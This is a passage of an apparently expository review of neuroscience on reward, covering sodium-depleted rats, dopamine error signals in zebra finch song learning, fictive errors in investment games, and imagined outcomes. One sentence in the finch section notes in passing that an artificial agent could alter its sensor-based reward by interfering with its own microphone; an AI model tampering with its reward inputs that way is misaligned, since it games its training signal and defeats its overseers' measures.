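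Byrnes objects that "model-based" covers two very different things here: the cortex's learned knowledge of which events follow which, and a fixed rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem about salt and sodium. The two accounts differ less on this point than their terms suggest, since both need a learned prediction and an unlearned evaluation.

Dayan and Berridge also consider a simpler mechanism that goes back to Ivan Pavlov. The lever might reactivate the brain's representation of a salty taste, and the circuits that judge real tastes would then respond to it. The rats' licking movements fit this idea.

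A 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill limits all these accounts. Rats whose neocortex had been removed could still change their response to something associated with salt the first time they needed salt. This response therefore doesn't require elaborate planning in the cortex, at least for simple associations. The result is also a slight problem for Byrnes's account, because his predictors get their input mainly from thoughts in the cortex and would have to rely on signals from elsewhere.

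### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is the theory behind the earlier formula in which reward is a reduction in drive. Two models apply it to salt, and both let the taste of salt stand in for the sodium it will provide. The reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

where D is the drive, H is the body's sodium level and K̂ is the amount of sodium that the taste predicts. The same forecast therefore gives a positive reward when the rat is short of sodium and a negative one when it has enough, just as a meal is rewarding only to a hungry animal.

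*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) used this formula to explain an odd result in sodium-depleted mice. Salt water delivered straight to the stomach did not reduce how much salt water the mice then drank, but a constant salty taste in the mouth did reduce it.

Lithium chloride provides stronger evidence that the reward follows the forecast, because it tastes like ordinary salt but does nothing for a sodium shortage. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models experiments in which sodium-depleted rats drank lithium chloride as readily as salt and released dopamine in response to both. Potassium chloride, which does not taste like sodium, had neither effect. The model adjusts K̂ through experience, so simulated rats with access to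 both salt and lithium chloride end up expecting about half the sodium that real salt provides. Simulated rats with only lithium chloride eventually stop drinking it, which the paper offers as a prediction for future experiments.

In this model, K̂ starts above zero because real rats release dopamine the first time they taste salt while depleted of it. This early forecast may therefore be innate, like the thirst neurons' response to sensations in the mouth.

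The simulated animals in both models, as built, would not approach the lever at first sight, because they learn the value of an action by trying it. Those of Uchida and colleagues need about 20 trials before they drink salt almost every time. If the sight of the lever could trigger K̂, however, the formula would produce an immediate switch, and the result would be very close to Byrnes's second route.

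### Dopamine in sodium-depleted rats

In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of six rats. A tone came before sugar solution on three-quarters of trials and before salt solution on the rest. When the rats had enough sodium, the neurons' activity rose for sugar and dropped below its usual level for salt. When the rats were sodium-depleted, it rose for salt, even more than for sugar. Because the same tone preceded both liquids, these recordings show a response to the taste of salt, not to a cue for it.

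Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens in response to both the taste of salt and a cue for it. The response to the taste changed with the rats' need for salt, whatever their earlier experience. The cue produced a dopamine response only after the rats had experienced salt as rewarding many times. After that, the response to the cue also depended on whether they currently needed salt.

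This result is the hardest to reconcile with reading the salt lever as a case of reward. If the innate circuits turn a forecast of salt into reward, and dopamine carries that signal, a cue should produce a dopamine response the first time the rat sees it while depleted. Robinson and Berridge did find more Fos in the ventral tegmental area, but Fos cannot show whether dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the lever appeared. The lever may have attracted the rats through a pathway that does not need such a burst.

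Drug experiments also suggest that the switch begins outside the dopamine system. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, depleted rats still drank as much salt. They conclude that dopamine neurons detect the change in salt's appeal but don't cause it. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem could be the source. But drinking salt differs from approaching a cue for it, and none of these studies blocked dopamine when rats first encountered the salt lever.

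### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most useful change to the original experiment would be a gap between the lever and the salt. Different groups of rats could learn with gaps of 0, 5 and 20 seconds, and the researchers would first check that every group had learned to avoid the lever. A second version could use rats raised with a steady supply of sodium and no salty-tasting food, to remove any lessons from mild salt need. The accounts make different predictions about the first sight of the lever during salt need:

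| Account | With a gap before the salt | Without earlier mild salt need |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's second route | Attraction fades quickly | Attraction remains |
| Incentive salience | Attraction fades quickly | Attraction remains |
| Model-based prediction | Attraction remains if the rat can look that far ahead | Attraction remains |
| Generalisation from mild need | Attraction remains | Attraction disappears |

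Like Byrnes, the incentive salience model makes the first prediction, because κ changes only the immediate reward in its equation and not the value of what comes later.

A new cue could distinguish between those two accounts. While the rats need salt, researchers would show a light just before the salt lever a few times, without giving any salt. If the lever produces real reward, the light should gain a positive value. If there is a firewall, the lever's stored value is still negative, so the light should gain no value or become slightly unpleasant. Recording dopamine release at the same time would show whether the rats can learn about the light from the lever without the dopamine response that Cone and colleagues failed to find.

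## Songbirds whose dopamine neurons score their own song

The salt rats changed their behaviour at once, but no recording has shown their dopamine neurons responding to a cue for salt before they had learned to like it. The zebra finch, a small songbird, offers more direct evidence because researchers have recorded its dopamine neurons while it practises its song, a skill whose standard of success it has to learn.

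A young male memorises an adult tutor's song, typically by 35 days of age, then practises until his own song settles at about 90 days. He can practise alone in a soundproof box, where nobody rewards or punishes his singing, so the signal that a rendition is good must come from his own brain. His genome cannot specify the whole target song, because birds with different tutors learn different songs.

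### Dopamine neurons and distorted syllables

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 finches. To make each bird hear mistakes he had not made, a computer monitored his song and played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable about 44 percent of the times he sang it. This technique is called distorted auditory feedback. The sound was as loud as normal song and had similar frequencies. In ten birds, it was a piece of one of the bird's own syllables, played at the wrong time.

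Seventeen of the 125 neurons reacted to the distortion. Their firing dropped by an average of 75 percent about 58 milliseconds after it began. When the computer did not distort the syllable, the same neurons fired 77 percent more just after the distortion would have come. Fourteen of the 125 were shown to send fibres to Area X, the part of the striatum involved in song, and 13 of those 14 were among the 17 that reacted.

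The burst is the more informative result because it occurred when the bird simply sang his normal syllable and heard it correctly. That would be good news only if he had expected something worse.

To test this, the researchers distorted two syllables at different rates in ten birds. Suppose a clean syllable has a quality of 1 and a distorted one a quality of 0. The expected quality is then the share of clean renditions, and the prediction error is the actual quality minus the expected one:

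| Share distorted | Expected quality | Error when clean | Burst found | Error when distorted | Dip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.51 | +0.49 | +67% | −0.51 | −59% |
| 20% | 0.80 | +0.20 | +22% | −0.80 | −63% |

The bursts fit the formula well, but the dips do not, because the rarely distorted syllable should have produced a clearly larger dip. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that the dips of dopamine neurons in reward experiments also vary little with how far the reward falls short of expectation.

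The birds probably did not simply dislike the noise. When the researchers played a silent bird recordings of his own song, the neurons responded no differently to distorted and clean versions. In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, Murdoch and colleagues (2018) found that noise bursts could even make birds prefer a place. They note that fewer than 15 percent of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the song system, and that noise activated many of the neurons that do not. The same noise can therefore signal a mistake in song learning and still attract a bird to a place.

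This separation limits what the recordings can show about reward in general. The song signal might be a specialised one that trains a single skill without making the bird feel better or worse, in which case it would not be what Byrnes calls valence. This fits with experiments in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024), where blocking one type of dopamine receptor in Area X slowed young birds' learning but did not make them sing less. Dopamine there seems to affect how a bird sings more than how much.

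### Where the comparison could take place

To produce these errors, the brain needs one signal for how far the latest sound was from the target and another for how far off that part of the song usually is. The first may come from the ventral intermediate arcopallium, or AIV, a region resembling auditory cortex. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found that AIV sends fibres to the part of the midbrain that contains the dopamine neurons. The AIV neurons that send these fibres become more active after distorted feedback, but only while the bird is singing. Damage to AIV impairs learning.

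AIV neurons fire more after a mistake and dopamine neurons fire less, so something has to reverse the signal. Chen, Puzerey and colleagues stimulated AIV in anaesthetised birds (*Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, 2019). In one pair of cells recorded together, the stimulation excited an inhibitory neuron, which could then silence a neuron projecting to Area X. However, three of the eight Area X-projecting neurons they tested responded only by firing more.

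The second signal may come from the ventral pallidum, which receives input from both AIV and regions that track the bird's position in the song. Six young birds with damage to this area grew up to copy song less accurately than seven controls. Chen, Puzerey and colleagues identified ten pallidal neurons that project to the ventral tegmental area. Five responded to errors, and five paused just before the syllable that the computer often distorted, as expected if their activity reflected its predicted quality. But other neurons in the group did the opposite, and nobody yet knows how the midbrain turns this mixture into a fairly uniform error signal.

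Both inputs can guide learning. Kearney, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Evaluative and Premotor Circuits Enable Vocal Learning in Songbirds*, used light to activate one of the inputs when the bird sang a chosen syllable in a particular way. Activating either input changed how the bird sang that syllable, but the changes went in opposite directions, with the AIV input acting like a punishment. In other experiments, activating dopamine fibres in Area X during high-pitched versions of a syllable made birds sing it higher.

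None of this explains how a memory of the tutor becomes a standard for judging sounds. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that memorising the song and detecting mistakes are the same process. In their model:

1. The young bird hears his tutor. Signals from a song-control area mark each moment of the song.
2. An auditory circuit learns to cancel the sound that normally comes at each moment, until the tutor's song produces little activity.
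3. When the bird later sings, a sound that matches the tutor's cancels out. A wrong sound leaves activity behind, and this activity measures the mistake.

The reward is R = −10e, where e is the average leftover activity. The prediction error is δ = R − V, where V is the learned value for that syllable. If e is 0.05, the reward is −0.5. If the bird usually does worse and V is −0.8, the prediction error is +0.3. An imperfect rendition is therefore reinforced if it is better than usual.

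A simple simulated singer learned to copy a tutor's syllables within 2,500 trials using this signal. The best version of the model also reproduced some features of recordings from a finch auditory area, including how neurons responded after the bird became deaf. But the model treats several brain areas as one circuit and assumes that the timing signals already exist when the tutor sings.

If something like this is right, it solves the wiring problem that Byrnes raised about learned concepts. The genome only has to connect AIV to the dopamine neurons so that more activity in AIV means less dopamine. Each bird's experience then determines which sounds activate AIV, so the genome doesn't have to specify the song.

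The learned part of the finch's circuit is trained differently from the learned part of Byrnes's. His predictors learn from corrections sent by innate circuits, but no innate circuit has a copy of the tutor's song to base corrections on. In the model of Gong and colleagues, the auditory circuit learns directly from the tutor's song. The finches therefore support the claim that learned content can enter reward more strongly than the claim that it enters through learned predictors like those Byrnes describes.

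### Ordinary practice in young birds

Distorted feedback is artificial, and most of these birds were adults that already knew their song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, 2025) instead measured dopamine in Area X while six young males practised undisturbed between the ages of 61 and 100 days. They tracked 25 syllables and compared each rendition of a syllable with the previous 11.

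For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the renditions that came closest to the bird's eventual adult version, relative to recent attempts. It fell after the worst renditions for all 25. The signal depended on current quality minus a weighted average of past quality, as a prediction error should. Over the next several hundred renditions within a day, a syllable tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

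This evidence is partly circular because song quality was measured against the bird's own adult song. If dopamine pushed a song towards an arbitrary end point, renditions near it would also have come with more dopamine. A further analysis helps with this problem by showing that, while a bird was adding a feature of his tutor's syllable to his own, renditions with the feature came with more dopamine than those without it. Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that proving cause and effect will require switching dopamine on or off during single syllables in young birds.

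Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine tracked the quality of each rendition. But a rise in dopamine in Area X does not always reflect the quality of the song, because fibres from a song-control area also triggered the release of acetylcholine there, which raised dopamine locally during singing. Learning required both chemicals, but only dopamine tracked quality.

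Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that as young birds learn, the dopamine peak moves from the end of the song's repeated phrase to its beginning, as temporal-difference learning predicts. In adults, however, suppressing dopamine near the start or end of the phrase made the songs of seven of ten birds deteriorate, often most severely after the suppression had stopped. Suppression in the middle of the phrase had this effect in only one of seven birds. Extra dopamine at the boundaries caused no consistent change. The peak may therefore help preserve a finished song rather than evaluate it.

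### Singing to a female

Males also sing to court females, and their dopamine signals change when they do. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X in 14 males. When a male sang to a female, the burst after an undistorted syllable was 64 percent smaller on average than when he sang alone. The dip after a distorted syllable was 27 percent smaller, though this change varied widely.

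Dopamine in Area X rose when a female called during a male's song. Her calls had much less effect when he was silent. Recorded calls, knocks and bursts of noise during his song did not reliably raise dopamine. In thirsty males, the dopamine response to a light that signalled water was weaker during singing, especially when they were singing to a female.

The same distorted syllable can therefore produce different dopamine signals depending on what the bird is trying to do. This resembles Byrnes's thirsty person, whose innate circuits respond to the thought of water only when the body needs it. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus may set the bird's priorities, but did not test this. The signal from comparing the song with the tutor's might also weaken before it reaches the dopamine neurons, because cortical responses to the bird's own voice may change during courtship.

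### A learned standard applied to a real sound

The finch learns both the quality it expects and the target. The expected quality is an ordinary learned value, but learning the target is unusual because the target is part of the reward. If two birds with different tutors heard themselves sing the same note, one could receive a good signal and the other a bad one.

However, the reward requires a sound. In the distortion experiments, the bird sang the right syllable, but the activity of his dopamine neurons dipped because he heard the wrong one. The dip persisted through days of training, although a bird might in principle have learned that the extra sound was not his own. Distorted sounds can also change how a bird sings. When Gadagkar and colleagues distorted only the low-pitched versions of a syllable, birds began to sing it higher, and when they distorted the high-pitched versions, birds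 sang it lower.

In terms of the spider example, the finch's reward is based on sensor readings, with a detector built by experience. Like any such reward, it can be changed by interfering with what the sensor picks up, as an artificial agent might do with its own microphone. A reward based on what the bird believed he had sung could have ignored the loudspeaker. The finch is therefore only a partial precedent for the person in bed who enjoys remembering a compliment, since that person hears nothing. It is unknown whether a finch gets any such signal from silently rehearsing his song.

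### Is matching the tutor an innate reward?

Young males go on improving their song for weeks in isolation, which is hard to explain if the tutor's song is only a secondary reward. On that account, the chick hears the song while his parents feed and warm him, so the sound may acquire a learned value, which he then pursues in his own singing. But a learned value should fade when no reward follows. One of Gadagkar and colleagues' birds sang a target syllable 49,716 times in 23 days, or about 2,160 times a day. At that pace, even with a learning rate of only 0.001, an unrewarded value would fall to 12 percent of its starting level in a day.

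The sceptic can reply that the brain might stop updating the memory of the tutor's song once the bird has stored it. That could well be true, but a stored target that trains everything else and no longer changes with its consequences serves as a reward function.

The rule "match the memorised song" is therefore best described as innate, though the bird learns from experience which song to match. Some features of the song may also be innate. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, report that zebra finches fostered by Bengalese finches copied their foster parents' syllables but kept the silent gaps typical of zebra finch song. "Innate" still describes the rule better than the circuit that carries it out. If the comparison takes place in auditory areas that learn, the innate part may be little more than the learning rule and the wiring to the dopamine neurons.

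### From finches to mammals

The dopamine midbrain and the striatum are connected in similar ways in birds and mammals, and Kasdin and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like the songbirds' helps people learn speech and music. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms of speech and vocal learning* describes a region of the human striatum that expresses many of the same genes as Area X. Scalp electrodes also pick up a characteristic signal from the front of the head when people make mistakes in music or speech. Gadagkar and colleagues note that this signal may be related to dopamine, but it is far less direct evidence than recordings from dopamine neurons.

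Zebra finches have a specialised brain system for song, a skill that few groups of animals learn. Evolution could have built a channel for this one standard alone, without a general way for learned ideas to produce reward. In a Zuckerman Institute statement about the courtship study, Vikram Gadagkar called it a big question whether the same systems are involved in learning to speak or play an instrument.

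The finches show that a vertebrate brain can compare an outcome with a learned standard and send the result to dopamine neurons. This makes it harder to argue that innate reward circuits could never use learned content. It is much weaker support for the hundreds of channels in Byrnes's model, or for rewards that need no outcome.

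## Dopamine and the striatum when outcomes are only imagined or missed

A finch's dopamine neurons respond to a song he has just heard, but people also react to outcomes that never happen. Someone who sells a share the day before its price doubles may feel bad, though they have lost nothing. A counterfactual outcome is what would have followed from another choice, and researchers call learning from such outcomes fictive learning. An imagined outcome is any event that a person or animal pictures without it happening, such as a chat with a friend on the other side of the world.

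When an outcome is only imagined or missed, the brain has to supply at least part of it. Any response in dopamine neurons or the striatum must therefore depend on something the brain has learned or worked out. That response could still reflect learned value rather than reward.

### Missed gains in an investment game

In 2007, Terry Lohrenz and colleagues scanned the brains of 54 people playing an investment game. Each player started with $100 and saw part of the price history of a real stock market. They chose what share of their money to invest, then saw the next price and their new total. They made 20 decisions in each of ten markets, and the researchers paid them what they had at the end.

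The fictive error is the best available payoff minus the payoff received. When the market rises, the best choice would have been to invest everything, so

f = (1 × r) − (b × r)

where r is the market's rise and b is the share invested. Suppose a player with $100 invests 40 percent and the market rises by 10 percent. The player gains $4 but could have gained $10, so the fictive error is $6. If the player expected to gain $2, the reward prediction error is +$2. The result is better than expected and worse than it could have been.

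After a large fictive error, players tended to invest more. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Activity in the ventral caudate, part of the striatum, rose and fell with the fictive error.

Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, compared 31 of these players, all nonsmokers, with 31 heavy smokers. The smokers played once after smoking as much as they wanted and once after abstaining since midnight. Fictive errors did not significantly affect the smokers' bets on either day, though their caudate responded to these errors as the nonsmokers' did. Ordinary prediction errors still influenced the smokers' bets, more strongly after they had smoked.

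A signal for missed gains can therefore appear in the striatum without changing what people do. Since reward is supposed to train choices, this is a reason not to treat the caudate response alone as a sign of reward. Chiu and colleagues suggest that fictive errors might come from an internal "supervisor" that corrects a person's choices alongside the usual reward-based learning. If so, the brain could use a missed gain to improve later bets and wouldn't need to mark it as bad.

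Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, had people play the game while using reappraisal, which means deliberately interpreting a situation differently. Reappraisal weakened the influence of fictive errors on their bets but did not change the influence of reward prediction errors. We would expect this if missing out is bad only because people think about what they could have had. But reappraisal could also have made people pay less attention to the missed gains.

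Monkeys keep track of missed rewards too. In *Fictive reward signals in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2009) recorded single neurons in this frontal area, which monitors the results of actions. The monkeys chose among options that gave different amounts of juice, shown as eight white cards in a circle (Live Science, *Monkeys Ponder What Could Have Been*), and then saw what the others would have given. Neurons responded to the juice the monkeys had missed, and the monkeys seemed to use this information in later choices.

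Recording single neurons avoids the uncertainties of fMRI. But the anterior cingulate is part of the cortex, which is a learning area in Byrnes's scheme, so we would expect it to represent missed rewards whether or not innate circuits respond to them. Dopamine activity is more direct evidence of whether those circuits respond.

### Dopamine measured during brain surgery

Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, had 17 people with Parkinson's disease play the investment game during surgery to implant a stimulating electrode deep in the brain. An extra carbon-fibre probe in the striatum measured dopamine ten times a second.

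Across all bets, the researchers found no reliable difference in dopamine between positive and negative reward prediction errors, though they had expected more dopamine after positive ones. A pattern appeared only when they sorted the results by how much the patient had invested. They concluded that dopamine combined the reward prediction error with a counterfactual error, which measures how much better or worse the result could have been.

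A simple formula shows how this could work:

signal = prediction error − k × missed gain

Suppose a patient has $100, expects to gain nothing, and sees the market rise by 10 percent. With k = 2, the formula gives the following signals. The last column shows what *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum* (Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague, 2016) reports for bets of about that size.

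| Share invested | Prediction error | Missed gain | Signal | Recorded dopamine after positive errors, compared with negative ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | 8 | −14 | Lower (bets of 10–50%) |
| 70% | +7 | 3 | +1 | No reliable difference (bets of 60–80%) |
| 100% | +10 | 0 | +10 | Higher (bets of 90–100%) |

The value k = 2 is only an illustration that happens to match the pattern, and nobody knows how the brain combines the two errors. If the market falls by 10 percent instead, all the signs reverse. A patient who invested 20 percent loses $2 but could have lost $10, and the signal is −2 + 2 × 8 = +14. In everyday terms, the first patient feels regret and the second feels relief. The review *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* links fictive errors directly to these feelings.

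On small bets, dopamine was lower after a gain than after a loss. A reward that depended only on money received could not produce this result. The brain seems to punish missing out, which would mean that it computes reward partly from an outcome that was only imagined.

Dopamine could instead carry a correction for learning, which would require no innate dislike of missing out. A learner can improve its betting by comparing each payoff with what the best bet would have paid. If it gained $2 when $10 was possible, the difference is −8, which means it invested too little. This correction would differ from the ordinary temporal-difference error, because a patient who had already placed a small bet never expected to receive $10.

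The evidence for the pattern itself is also thin. The 17 patients, 16 men and one woman aged 42 to 76, had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Lohrenz and colleagues reply that the patients' bets did not differ significantly from those of healthy players. But they pooled the patients' results, and the comparison for the largest bets rests on 218 decisions, or about 13 per patient. That comparison leaves out large prediction errors, and the one for small bets also leaves out cases in which the prediction error and the market moved in opposite directions. In later recordings, surgical patients playing a different choice game did show dopamine changes that matched ordinary prediction errors. The mixture may occur only in games that show people what they have missed, or it may not appear in a larger sample.

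### What brain scans can say about dopamine

Lohrenz and colleagues compared the patients' dopamine with the fMRI scans from 2007. The striatal fMRI signal was higher after positive errors on small and medium bets and showed no reliable difference on the largest ones, so it did not reverse with bet size. When they sorted the results only by whether the market had risen or fallen, the fMRI signal was higher after a rise, while dopamine was higher after a fall.

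The two methods were used on different people, some of them ill, and the dopamine differences appeared within 0.4 seconds of the result, while the fMRI signal takes several seconds to develop. Even so, the disagreement fits findings in animals. In rats, stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex weakens the striatum's fMRI response to dopamine neurons, so the fMRI signal must reflect more than dopamine release. An fMRI response in the striatum is evidence of something related to value or prediction, but it cannot establish that dopamine increased. This limits all the human studies of imagination described below, because they rely on fMRI.

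### Rats that pause at a choice point

Animals may also consider outcomes before they choose. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way and then the other. During these pauses, place cells for the path ahead fired in sequence, first along one arm and then along the other. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that the hippocampus can switch between representing two upcoming paths at a steady eight cycles a second.

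Matthijs van der Meer and Redish then found that neurons in the ventral striatum that fire when a rat receives food also fired at the choice point, where there was no food. The effect disappeared as the route became a habit. They proposed that the rat predicts where each path leads and then evaluates the outcome according to its current needs. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* accepts that rats plan flexibly, but notes that parts of this explanation lack direct evidence. In particular, researchers know little about how an expected outcome becomes linked to the action that would bring it about.

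The order of events seems to differ in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging outcomes. In recordings reported in *The Road Not Taken*, neurons there that respond to reward also fired while rats paused. But the reward signal rose only after the rat had turned back from the first direction it looked in, and it fell again as the rat set off towards the feeders. The signal was also too general to show which flavour of food the rat expected. *The Road Not Taken* interprets the activity as coming after the rat had already decided. If so, the rat was anticipating a reward it had chosen to pursue, and the activity could not have helped it choose.

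The sequence in the hippocampus and ventral striatum resembles the first step of Byrnes's circuit, in which learned predictors take a thought as input, but none of these recordings covers the innate step that follows. We would expect a striatal neuron to fire both for food and for the thought of food if it were part of a learned value function that takes its input from a model of the maze.

### Dopamine neurons and inferred value

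Dopamine neurons do respond to values that an animal has inferred. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, showed this with 14 rats and four sounds, A to D:

1. The rats heard A followed by B, and C followed by D. They received no food.
2. They then learned that food came with B but not with D.
3. Finally, they heard A and C again without food.

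In the last stage, the rats spent more time at the food cup during A than during C, though neither sound had ever come with food. The researchers recorded 52 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons from their firing pattern. These neurons fired more to A than to C.

The simplest temporal-difference learner could not do this. In the first stage, B had a value of 0, so the error on passing from A to B was 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and A's value stayed at 0. If the second stage raised B's value to 8, A's stored value would still be 0, because the rats did not hear A during that stage. A learner that remembers that B follows A can work out a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for A when it hears A again.

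The neurons also responded to C, perhaps because the rats had not heard it for days, or because it reminded them of the rewarded sound. Since the rats had heard A and C equally often, neither explanation accounts for the stronger response to A. Neurons that responded very differently to B and D also tended to respond very differently to A and C, with a correlation of 0.63. Sadacca and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons respond to inferred and directly learned values in much the same way. In their commentary *The expanding role of dopamine*, Doll and Daw (2016) likewise see growing evidence that these neurons play a more sophisticated role in predicting reward than researchers had thought.

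The results could fit the simpler learner if B reminded the rats of A while they were eating, because A could have gained a stored value then. The rats would still have used a memory of which sounds go together, but in the second stage rather than during the test.

Either way, the experiment helps connect the wiring to the behaviour of the salt rats. It shows that an animal's knowledge of the world can reach dopamine neurons even if that knowledge has never been directly paired with reward. But food was good for these rats throughout, so they only had to work out that it was coming, and a learned value function could supply its value. In Byrnes's terms, the innate circuits could have deferred to the valence guess for the whole test.

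According to *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, dopamine neurons in rats also respond when the sensory features of an expected reward change but its value stays the same. A burst of dopamine after an inferred or imagined event might therefore reflect an error in the brain's model of the world rather than an error in predicted value.

### Imagining a friend in a neutral place

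People can change their own preferences by imagining things. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked volunteers to list people and places they knew and rate how much they liked each one. The researchers then paired 28 neutral places with 14 people the volunteer liked a lot and 14 the volunteer disliked. In the scanner, volunteers pictured meeting each person at the paired place, and they imagined each meeting three times.

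Afterwards, the volunteers liked the places more than before, and the increase was larger for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. The difference was large by the usual standards of psychology (0.87 standard deviations). During the imagined meetings, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, was more active the more the volunteer liked the person. This activity also predicted how much the volunteer's liking for the place would increase.

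The scanning results come from only 18 people, because the researchers excluded 12 others, mostly for moving their heads too much. But they registered their plan for a second study in advance, and 30 new volunteers showed a similar difference of 0.69 standard deviations. This replication makes the effect on ratings more convincing than most findings in this section, though both studies came from the same research group and volunteers might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

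Oddly, participants also came to like places more when they were paired with disliked people, perhaps because repeatedly thinking about any place makes it more appealing. The study had no neutral people for comparison, so it cannot show whether imagining a disliked person lowers the value of a place.

### Prediction errors from imagined events

A learned value could simply have spread from the friend to the place. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) used only acquaintances about whom the volunteers felt neutral, so learning had to depend more on the experience of imagining.

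On each of 96 trials, volunteers chose between two acquaintances, then spent eight seconds imagining an event with the person they chose, such as being wished a happy birthday or getting their bicycle back broken. For two of the acquaintances, 80 percent of the events were pleasant, compared with 30 percent for two others. Volunteers rated how pleasant each imagined event was, and the researchers used this rating as the reward.

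The model works like the temporal-difference rule without a next state. Each acquaintance starts with a value of 0.5. A pleasant event counts as 1 and an unpleasant one as 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, a first pleasant event gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and raises the value to 0.6. If the next event with that person is unpleasant, the error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and the value falls to 0.48.

The 49 volunteers came to prefer the acquaintances who featured in more pleasant events. They also liked these people more after the experiment, and volunteers with stronger preferences tended to show larger increases in liking (a correlation of 0.40). Of five models, the one above best explained the choices of 32 volunteers. For 11 others, a model in which people just repeat earlier choices did better. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the calculated prediction error.

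The choices alone would not show much, because the researchers had told volunteers to pick the person more likely to bring a pleasant event, and a volunteer could do that well by counting. Counting less easily explains why volunteers came to like some acquaintances more, although they did not come to dislike the acquaintances in the less pleasant events.

Imagining an event is also hard to separate from reading about it, because the sentence describing the event stayed on the screen for the full eight seconds. Dabas and colleagues found that a response lasting the whole period fitted striatal activity better than a brief reaction when the sentence appeared. They also found that volunteers felt more strongly about the events in the pleasant condition when their brain activity suggested vivid imagery. Both findings suggest that the striatum was responding to imagination, but people can also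 keep thinking about a sentence while it is in front of them.

In an earlier imaging study, *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network*, people imagined future events based on words, some of which were linked to reward. While people were first constructing the event, the rewarded words produced more activity in the ventral striatum and in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. The study found no significant difference while they filled in the details. This raises a similar problem, because the brain may have been responding to the word more than to the imagined scene.

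### Reward from a thought or value from a world model

Suppose the striatal signal that Dabas and colleagues measured really is a prediction error caused by imagining. It could still arise in two ways. Let the acquaintance have a value of 0.5, and use the temporal-difference formula without discounting:

- Learned value only: the imagined birthday greeting produces no reward but has a learned value of 1, because such greetings have been pleasant before. The error is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
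- Reward from a thought: innate circuits respond to the imagined greeting with a reward of 1, and nothing further follows. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The errors are identical, so neither the choices nor the scans can distinguish the two accounts. Most of the results on missed, imagined and inferred outcomes have this problem. They show that the brain evaluates events that have not happened, which any theory that gives the brain a learned model of the world and a value function would predict. But if we accept that Sadacca and colleagues' rats did the inference during the test, the results rule out the view that dopamine depends only on stored values for cues directly paired with reward.

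Repetition could help to separate the accounts for imagined events. Volunteers would imagine the same pleasant but unlikely event dozens of times over several weeks, then imagine it with an acquaintance for the first time. If the event had only a learned value, repetition without any real outcome should have removed most of that value, so imagining the event should no longer increase their liking for the acquaintance much. If it still increased liking as much as on the first day, that would favour the reward account. A weaker effect would settle little, because a rewarding thought can also fade in Byrnes's model.

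For missed gains, an experiment could first test whether missing out acts as a punishment. Players could see one symbol after winning $4 when no more was possible, and another after winning $4 when they could have won $10. Neither symbol would carry information about how to bet. Players would have a reason to dislike the second symbol if missing out is a punishment, but not if it only produces a signal that corrects their betting. Even if they clearly disliked it, the punishment might not be innate, since people have plenty of time to learn that missed opportunities are bad.

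The strongest evidence would come from an outcome that the animal infers and has never found good. Rats could first hear a tone followed by a light, and later learn that the light predicts very salty water, which they find disgusting. Researchers would then make the rats short of sodium for the first time and play the tone while recording dopamine neurons. A value function trained on the rats' own experience should give the tone a negative or zero value. A burst of dopamine would mean that the brain had inferred that salt was coming and valued it by a rule the rats had no chance to learn.

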